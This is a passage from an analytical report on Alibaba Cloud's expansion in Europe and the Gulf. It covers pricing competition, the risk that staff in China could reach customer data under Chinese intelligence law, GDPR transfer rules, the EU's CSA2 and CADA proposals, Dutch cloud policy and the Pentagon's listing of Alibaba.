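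Alibaba Cloud also has a smaller European network than Amazon. After the Amsterdam opening, it had at least nine zones in four European regions. Amazon has 24 zones, three in each of eight European regions, not counting the separate cloud it built in Germany for customers concerned about sovereignty.

Amazon doesn't have a full region in the Netherlands, but Microsoft and Google have had one for years. The French provider Scaleway also rents out servers in Amsterdam, and Leaseweb is a Dutch company. Google also has a region in Finland, and the Finnish company Verda rents out AI chips there. FrenchWeb reports that Verda wants to become a full AI cloud. Verda can buy Nvidia's newest chips, which Alibaba cannot install in Finland without an American license.

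A newcomer can try to win customers with low prices. Alibaba did this in Frankfurt, but it announced no prices for Amsterdam at the opening.

Undercutting the American companies would not be enough for Alibaba, because European providers often charge less than they do for plain servers. The difference can be large for customers who send out a lot of data. Amazon has long charged about 9 cents per gigabyte for traffic from its European sites to the internet, with small discounts for larger volumes. A video site that sends out 50,000 gigabytes a month would pay about $4,300 for the traffic alone. OVHcloud includes this traffic in the price of its European cloud servers, and the German provider Hetzner includes a generous allowance.

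Alibaba has a better chance of competing on the price of AI models. Yuan said the company's newest large model, Qwen4-Max, costs on average 60% less to use than its predecessor, according to HK01. The price fell by about 30% for cached text, which is text whose processing results the provider has stored so that the model doesn't have to process it again.

Suppose a customer service program sends the same 10,000-token manual with every 500-token question, and cached text costs a tenth as much as new text. Reading each request then costs as much as

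500 + 10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,500 new tokens.

A 30% cut in the cache price saves the equivalent of 300 tokens, or a fifth of that cost. But European providers can run any Qwen model that Alibaba has released for download, so they can compete on price with Alibaba's own model.

For ordinary cloud services, the savings also have to cover the cost of moving. A company that spends €1 million a year with Amazon would save €200,000 a year if Alibaba charged 20% less, so a move costing €500,000 would take two and a half years to pay for itself. A customer who had moved to Alibaba's Sydney region on those terms less than two and a half years before it closed would have lost money.

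From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act is due to stop cloud providers from charging customers to switch providers. That makes it cheaper both to try Alibaba and to leave it. But much of the cost of a move is the staff time needed to rewrite and test software, which the law doesn't reduce.

### Chinese rivals in the Gulf

Other Chinese providers are expanding in the Gulf, mainly in Saudi Arabia. In September, BytePlus announced its region on Mobily's infrastructure. Global Times reports that Tencent Cloud signed a memorandum of understanding with the Saudi firm Nourah Information Technology Company on 1 September to explore cooperation in cloud computing, AI and data analysis. The memorandum is weak evidence of new data centers, but Tencent had already announced a $150 million investment in a Saudi region in early 2025.

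Huawei is further along, having opened a region in Riyadh in 2023. Global Times also reports that Huawei planned to start selling its new AI Cluster Service abroad on 30 November and AgentArts, its platform for AI agents, on 30 December. Neither product is specifically for the Gulf.

Alibaba entered Saudi Arabia early through its Riyadh partner region. Its partner there is the Saudi Cloud Computing Company, a joint venture founded in 2022 in which the Saudi telecom operator stc holds a majority stake and Alibaba Cloud a minority. BytePlus is taking a similar approach with Mobily. Local telecom operators already have buildings, power and business customers, and their involvement may make a Chinese cloud more acceptable to Saudi companies.

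Chinese providers may have trouble winning the biggest AI projects in the region. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, has chosen American chips, and so has the UAE. Banks, shops and game companies that need ordinary cloud services are a more realistic market.

Relying on local partners also carries risks. In Malaysia, two data center projects for ByteDance, BytePlus's parent company, ran into financing trouble, according to Bloomberg figures cited by ServerNews. One developer's $488 million in financing was delayed, and $480 million for the other project was frozen after the United States tightened its chip rules. Alibaba rents most of its capacity abroad, so similar trouble at a landlord could delay its own sites.

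### Local customers or Chinese companies abroad?

Alibaba Cloud does not publish how much of its European revenue comes from Chinese companies. The customers named in its press releases are a poor guide, because a company opening a site in Amsterdam has more reason to advertise its Dutch customers than to mention a Chinese retailer that followed it abroad.

Alibaba Cloud's main customers for ordinary servers and databases in Europe are probably still Chinese companies and Alibaba's own businesses, since many of them already use it at home and its Chinese ownership is less likely to worry them. Turkey may be similar if Trendyol becomes the largest user of Alibaba Cloud's region there.

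Local customers probably matter more for AI models. On OpenRouter, a platform through which developers buy access to many companies' models, Chinese models processed nearly 61.2 trillion tokens in one week of September, according to Global Times. But that figure includes models from Alibaba's Chinese competitors, and other companies can host the models that are free to download, so much of this demand may never reach an Alibaba data center.

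Chinese AI developers also rent computing abroad, mostly to use American chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October that 24% of China's computing capacity would come from data centers abroad by the end of 2026, with three quarters of those centers in Southeast Asia, iG reports. If the centers are similar in size on average, only about 6% of China's capacity would come from other regions abroad, including Europe and the Gulf. The American rule from November makes such rentals harder everywhere, so Chinese AI developers are unlikely to fill the new sites in Amsterdam, Helsinki or Istanbul.

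## Security law and control of data in 2026

A company that rents an Alibaba Cloud server in Amsterdam can find out where its data is more easily than who can read it, because access depends on Alibaba Cloud's engineers, its software and the laws that bind its parent company in Hangzhou. In 2026 the EU debated two bills on this problem, the Dutch government tightened its cloud policy, and the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies. None of these actions prevents a private European company from using Alibaba Cloud.

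### Who can reach the data

Suppose a Dutch insurer keeps its claims database in the new region. The database runs on a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares a physical server with other customers' virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor divides the server among these machines. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can normally copy the insurer's virtual disk or read the machine's memory without the insurer's passwords.

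Cloud providers limit their administrators' access. An engineer typically has to request access for a particular task, and that access is recorded and expires after a few hours. These controls protect well against a dishonest employee but poorly against the company's management, which can change them. Alibaba Cloud does not appear to have said whether the administrators of its Amsterdam region work in the Netherlands, Singapore or China.

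Technical support can also give people abroad access to data. When a database fails at 3 a.m. in Amsterdam, it is morning in Hangzhou, and the engineers who wrote the software are at work. One of them may connect to the server to find the fault and see customers' claims, even though the file stays in Amsterdam. Error reports can also contain some of this data. The insurer could insist on European support staff, but it might then wait longer for repairs.

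Software updates are the hardest to check because the local staff who install them cannot inspect every line. A provider's developers can use an update to change what the cloud software copies and where it sends the copies. Even if only Dutch employees ran the Amsterdam region, the insurer would still depend on developers in China.

How well encryption protects an insurer's data on Alibaba Cloud depends on who holds the key. If Alibaba Cloud creates and stores the key, encryption protects the data if a disk is stolen, but not from Alibaba Cloud itself. If the insurer manages its key through Alibaba Cloud's Key Management Service, it can withdraw the key, but Alibaba Cloud still runs the system that holds it. The insurer gets the most protection by keeping the key in its own building and approving each use.

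The server still has to decrypt data to work on it, but some processors keep the memory encrypted so that the hypervisor can't read it. In 2025, researchers defeated this protection on Intel and AMD chips by placing equipment worth less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the provider always has, though hackers rarely do. Encryption also doesn't prevent a provider from switching off a service.

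### Alibaba's duties under Chinese law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". They must also keep secret any intelligence work they learn of. The article clearly covers Alibaba's companies and engineers in China, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers data in Europe.

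On a broad reading, China's National Intelligence Law applies to Alibaba Cloud's foreign subsidiaries. Article 7 has no geographical limit, and Article 10 lets intelligence agencies work abroad as well as at home. An agency might not need to approach a subsidiary, because it could turn to an engineer in Hangzhou who has access to a server in Amsterdam.

On the narrow reading, the duty does not apply outside China. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued in a 2018 opinion for Huawei that the law did not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad, and that it gave no agency the power to order backdoors in Huawei's products. Supporters of this view also stress the phrase "in accordance with law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of people and organizations. The Chinese government says it does not ask companies to break other countries' laws.

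The narrow reading is plausible for a foreign subsidiary that runs its own systems with its own staff. Alibaba Cloud's customers outside mainland China usually sign with a group company in Singapore, which helps its legal case a little, but much less if people in China can access the data. A Chinese company also has no realistic way to challenge an intelligence order in an independent court, so the limits in Article 8 are hard to enforce.

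Alibaba and the Chinese government both have good reason to avoid such orders, because one proven case in Europe would probably ruin Alibaba Cloud's business there. Spying on an ordinary insurer is therefore unlikely. The risk is higher for a ministry or a company like ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machines that China cannot buy, because their secrets might be worth the damage to Alibaba's business.

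### Remote access under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the transfer of personal data out of the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The easiest legal basis for a transfer is an "adequacy decision", in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data about as well as the EU does. China doesn't have one. Without one, a company can use standard contract clauses, but it must check whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to comply with them.

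In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million under EU data protection rules: €485 million for transferring European users' data to China and €45 million for telling users too little about the transfers. TikTok had let employees in China read the data remotely. The regulator treated that access as a transfer, although the main servers were elsewhere.

TikTok had to show that the data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, and it failed to do so. The regulator did not have to prove that Chinese agencies had obtained any data. In its own legal assessment, TikTok had acknowledged that Chinese laws, including the National Intelligence Law, differ materially from European standards.

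TikTok said it had never received a request from Chinese authorities for European users' data and had never given them any. It appealed, and the Irish High Court put the order to stop the transfers on hold. TikTok had told the regulator that it stored no European data in China, but admitted in April 2025 that it had discovered a limited amount on servers there.

By the same reasoning, an engineer in Hangzhou who opens the insurer's database would be transferring data to China. The insurer decides how its customers' data is used, so it would share responsibility with Alibaba Cloud. The insurer's safest course is a contract that forbids access from China, with technical barriers to enforce it. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a group's worldwide annual revenue. For Alibaba, that would be about 43 billion yuan ($6.5 billion) based on annualized September-quarter revenue, though regulators rarely come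 close to the maximum.

The GDPR does not protect a carmaker's engineering drawings, because they aren't personal data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take reasonable measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing such data when that access would conflict with EU law. Alibaba Cloud could therefore receive a Chinese order to hand over data that EU law prohibits it from handing over.

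### Alibaba's reply and the American comparison

In Europe, Alibaba Cloud answers concerns about control of data mostly by offering to store it locally. When it announced its Dutch region, the company said the region would serve customers who need to process and store data in the Netherlands and within Europe. It also has security certificates. In 2017, for instance, it passed an audit in Germany against C5, a catalogue of cloud security requirements from the government's cybersecurity agency. Such an audit is good evidence that a provider has working controls, but it cannot show how the provider would respond to a secret order.

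Alibaba Cloud could do more to assure customers about who can access their data. TikTok hired the British security firm NCC Group to monitor access to its European data, but Alibaba Cloud does not appear to have announced anything similar for its public regions. Of its products, Apsara Stack gives customers the most control because they run the software themselves.

American providers face a similar objection. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the server is. A University of Cologne opinion for the German interior ministry concluded that this includes data in EU data centers, according to *Cloud*, an article on the German site Digital-Magazin. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American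 authorities.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell "sovereign" services in Europe, but concern about the Cloud Act remains, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. Europeans also worry about losing access to American technology. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* cites the abrupt suspension of a leading American AI model in June 2026 as a demonstration of Europe's dependence.

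Chinese and American providers are in different legal positions. An American provider can challenge an order before an independent judge, and in 2023 the European Commission adopted an adequacy decision for American companies that join a data protection scheme. However, some American intelligence orders are also secret. An American provider is easier to defend if a buyer mainly wants to satisfy EU law, but neither suits a buyer who wants no foreign control at all. FrenchWeb notes that even a European provider may depend on foreign hardware and software.

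### Documented incidents and assessed risks

There is no public evidence that Chinese authorities have obtained a European customer's data from Alibaba Cloud. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law would require the people involved to keep quiet.

The clearest documented case of state pressure on Alibaba Cloud followed its discovery of a serious vulnerability in Log4j, a free program used in a huge number of business systems. One of its engineers found the flaw in November 2021 and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the program, as security researchers normally do. But Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing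 partnership for six months for not reporting the flaw to it promptly.

The case matters to customers in Europe because attackers can use an unrepaired flaw to enter their systems. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry's system passes vulnerabilities on to bodies that work with Chinese intelligence. The council was assessing how the agencies could use them, and no one has traced an attack on a European customer to a flaw that Alibaba Cloud reported.

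Two other cases were ordinary security failures. A Chinese regulator found that Alibaba Cloud leaked customers' registration details to a business partner in 2019, which the company blamed on an employee who broke its rules. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell records on about a billion people from a Shanghai police database that ran on Alibaba's cloud. Security researchers traced that leak to a management page that needed no password, which may have been the customer's mistake.

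The best-documented misuse of access from China involves ByteDance, which admitted in December 2022 that employees, some of them in China, had looked up journalists' TikTok data to find the source of leaks. The employees were acting for the company, not the state, but the case shows that staff in China could access foreign users' data and that internal rules did not stop them from misusing it.

In 2024, Dutch military intelligence attributed a breach of a Dutch defense research network to Chinese state hackers. The hackers got in through equipment from the American company Fortinet, so avoiding Chinese suppliers would not have prevented the breach.

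European suspicions about Alibaba remain unproven. Belgium's security service confirmed in 2023 that it was monitoring Alibaba's logistics center at Liège airport for possible espionage. Alibaba denied wrongdoing, and the service has published no evidence of spying there.

### CSA2 and the retreat from naming countries

On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed CSA2, a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act. One aim, according to the Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies*, is to reduce the risks from foreign suppliers of information and communications technology. The proposal covers 18 critical sectors, including cloud services, Free Malaysia Today reported. It named no country but was widely understood to be mainly about China.

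Under the original plan, the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern and then classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, those suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, standard-setting and public procurement. The Commission could also make companies in critical sectors remove equipment they had bought legally. Restrictions first required a formal risk assessment, which the Commission or at least three member states could start.

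Designation of China might have forced a power company or hospital to leave Alibaba Cloud. Because cloud computing is also a critical sector, Alibaba Cloud might have had to remove high-risk components from its European sites, which could include its own servers and chips.

Chinese businesses objected from the start. A Huawei spokesman said that excluding suppliers by country of origin, without factual evidence or technical standards, violated EU principles and World Trade Organization rules. In July, China's trade promotion agency, CCPIT, reported similar complaints from Chinese companies and asked the EU to delete or substantially change the country-specific provisions, according to Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026). CCPIT also said the draft went further than security required.

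It is fair to demand evidence before a company loses existing business. But testing current software cannot rule out a harmful update next year, so a regulator that waits for proof may act too late. The Commission therefore considered the laws a supplier is subject to as well as its products.

Many EU governments disliked the plan too, though for different reasons. Germany and Spain led the opposition in May, according to Global Times' *Germany, Spain reportedly push back on European plan to ban Chinese firms*, which cites Bloomberg. They wanted national governments to keep control over the choice of suppliers, feared retaliation and thought bans would make AI infrastructure more expensive. The Netherlands also asked the EU to consider possible retaliation, the Greek business site ot.gr reports.

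Several governments also questioned whether the EU had the legal power to make such decisions, Mondaq reports. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's top court, supported their position in a separate case, arguing that each member state decides how to protect its own national security. Eight industry associations, representing mobile operators, carmakers, cloud companies and others, warned negotiators about the cost of replacing equipment, according to iDNES.cz's *Brusel couvá. Plošný zákaz čínských technologií neprojde, státy chtějí posuzovat jednotlivé firmy*.

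In late November, member states dropped country designation from the draft. Citing Politico, Kitson (2026) attributes the decision to fear of economic retaliation from Beijing in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU called the decision a constructive step.

Alibaba is less likely to face restrictions than it was in January, but regulators could still restrict or ban a single company's technology after a risk assessment for a sector. According to a commentary in iDNES.cz, the criteria for judging countries remain in the text and would now apply to companies. They include whether the state can access data, whether its courts are independent and how it handles software flaws. Alibaba can change its contracts and support arrangements but not China's courts, so reviewing companies individually could lead to the same result as a national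 blacklist.

Huawei is still a more obvious target than Alibaba Cloud. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026) reports that mobile operators would have up to 36 months to remove key components after a list of high-risk suppliers is published. There seems to be no comparable deadline for cloud services.

Member states hope to agree on a common position by the end of 2026. Parliament has yet to decide whether to accept the change and is due to vote in February 2027. Markéta Gregorová, who leads Parliament's work on the bill, also favors judging individual suppliers. Bart Groothuis, a liberal Dutch member also working on the bill, called the change completely unacceptable and said that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could make the EU geopolitically irrelevant. After the vote, Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the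 final law, so an EU restriction on Alibaba Cloud under CSA2 is unlikely for some time.

### The Dutch government's cloud policy

The Netherlands is tightening its cloud rules for government data before the EU has settled its own. Ministries have been allowed to use commercial cloud services since 2022, but in July 2026 the state secretary for the digital economy, Aerdts, presented a stricter policy. Security.NL reports that the policy advises against using the public cloud for email, document management and sensitive personal data. Existing public cloud systems are to move elsewhere after a transition period. Ministries that do use a public cloud must keep storage and processing within the European Economic Area, and they still may not put state secrets in a public cloud.

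Kathmann, a member of parliament, sent Aerdts 27 questions, including why the policy only "advises" against such use and why it has no budget. She also asked whether the government would meet parliament's target for at least 30% of government cloud services to be Dutch or European by 2029.

Alibaba Cloud's Amsterdam region could meet the storage requirement, though the company would also have to keep support staff in China from processing the data. But the policy removes much of the work a ministry might have given Alibaba, and the company would not count toward the 30% target because a data center in Amsterdam does not make it a European provider. In 2023, the government also advised its officials not to keep apps from countries with hostile cyber programs, including China, on their work phones. A ministry that follows that advice is unlikely to choose Alibaba for a database.

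The policy covers central government, so the Dutch insurer can still choose Alibaba Cloud. But the government's caution may be hard to ignore when the insurer's board asks about the risks.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In public procurement, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) could affect Alibaba sooner than CSA2, because its tests of foreign control do not require a finding against a particular company. The Commission presented it on 3 June 2026 to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The act would sort cloud services into four assurance levels, and public bodies would choose a level based on risk.

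| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data | Alibaba Cloud's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data in European data centers | 70% | Doubtful, because of Chinese reporting rules |
| 2 | No remote shutdown by a non-EU state | 20% | Poor |
| 3 | EU headquarters and control, staff with EU citizenship | 9% | Practically none |
| 4 | Full control of the software, with no foreign interference | 1% | None |

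The requirements and the first three shares come from *Cloud*, and the last share comes from Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. The final column is an inference from the draft rules.

Alibaba Cloud may not qualify even for Level 1, despite its data centers in Amsterdam, Paris and Frankfurt. According to the article on American AI bans, a provider at that level must guarantee that it has no duty to report unexploited vulnerabilities to a foreign state. China imposes such a duty, and a Chinese ministry punished Alibaba Cloud in the Log4j case. The Singapore company could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it, but many of the developers who would find a flaw work in China. If this condition stays in the law, Alibaba could lose access even to routine government work.

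At level 2 and above, auditors would examine a provider's shareholders up to the ultimate owners, ComplexDiscovery reports. Level 3 would make an exception for some foreign providers if the Commission first approved their country. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* explains that the country needs an adequacy decision on data protection, which China lacks. American providers might qualify for the exception. Level 4 has no such exception, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

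The rules could extend to private companies. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on 11 November. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* says they want private companies in critical sectors to assess whether an essential activity needs level 2, 3 or 4. A Dutch hospital might then have to keep its operating-room system off Alibaba Cloud but could still host its public website there. Alibaba's natural customers, such as retailers and game studios, would mostly be unaffected.

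The same bill could also help Alibaba. It aims to triple Europe's data center capacity in five to seven years with simpler permits, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The draft does not restrict who may build the new centers. More space and power would benefit Alibaba, which rents most of its capacity abroad, even if European governments never become its customers.

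Critics disagree about whether the bill is too strict or too weak. A study by the think tank ECIPE put the bill's cost at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. It attributed 69% of the bill's real-world impact to redesigning software and rewriting code. ITPro notes that a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for the study, so its funders have an interest in a high figure. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026) argues that the draft is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives.

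CADA is still at an early stage. On 1 December, EU ministers only took note of a progress report, according to TASR's *Ministerstvo*. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said ministers increasingly agreed that Europe must reduce its dependence. The EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027, after the deadline for Alibaba's new regions in Finland and Turkey.

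### The Pentagon list and American pressure

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba gave China's military technical support for operations against American targets and gave the Chinese government access to customer data. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them false.

On 13 February 2026, the Pentagon published a list of Chinese military companies that included Alibaba, but withdrew it the same day without explanation, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties*. It added Alibaba again on 8 June, and that listing is still in force. Both times, Alibaba said it was "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", as Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Alibaba and others to list of firms* (2026) and later reports show.

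The Pentagon's published reason for listing Alibaba is much narrower than the memo's claims. CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies* reports that the Pentagon cited Alibaba's affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which punished Alibaba Cloud over Log4j. Under American law, such a tie can count as a contribution to China's defense industry. Almost every large Chinese technology company deals with that ministry, so the listing is poor evidence that Alibaba has helped with a military operation.

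Alibaba sued in June to be removed from the US blacklist. On 26 October, a federal judge in California stopped the government from enforcing a ban on Pentagon business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, but did not rule on the listing, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. Courts upheld the listings of the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai in 2025, so Alibaba may find it difficult to overturn its own.

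The listing bars direct Pentagon contracts with Alibaba and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of its products or services through third parties, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. It is not a sanction, and a Dutch retailer can use Alibaba Cloud without breaking American law. But a European defense company that sells to the Pentagon would have to keep Alibaba's services out of what it sells. It might drop Alibaba Cloud altogether because that is simpler than explaining which uses are allowed.

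The Business Times reports that Washington also wants other governments to choose American AI over Chinese AI. In 2020, the State Department's "Clean Network" campaign had already named Alibaba among the cloud providers it wanted to keep away from Americans' sensitive data, and invited allies to join. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. Such offers suit governments that don't object to American control, but they do little for Europeans who want to depend on neither the United States nor China.

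### Policy in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates

Turkey and the UAE have been more concerned with where data is held and who supervises the service than with the provider's nationality. Neither has announced a general ban on Chinese cloud providers.

Turkey's cybersecurity law of March 2025 also favors domestic suppliers. It requires public bodies and critical infrastructure operators to buy cybersecurity products and services from suppliers authorized by a new Cybersecurity Presidency. Alibaba's security tools might need approval before it could sell them to a power company, although an ordinary server isn't a cybersecurity product.

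In the UAE, the rules depend on the type of data and the customer. A 2019 law generally forbids sending patients' health data abroad, which gives a hospital billing firm like ACCUMED a good reason to use a data center in Dubai. Storing those records locally might not be enough to comply if engineers in China could open them remotely. Dubai also requires cloud providers that serve its government bodies to pass a local security certification. The largest political limit on Alibaba in the UAE is still the country's promise to Washington to cut its AI ties with China.
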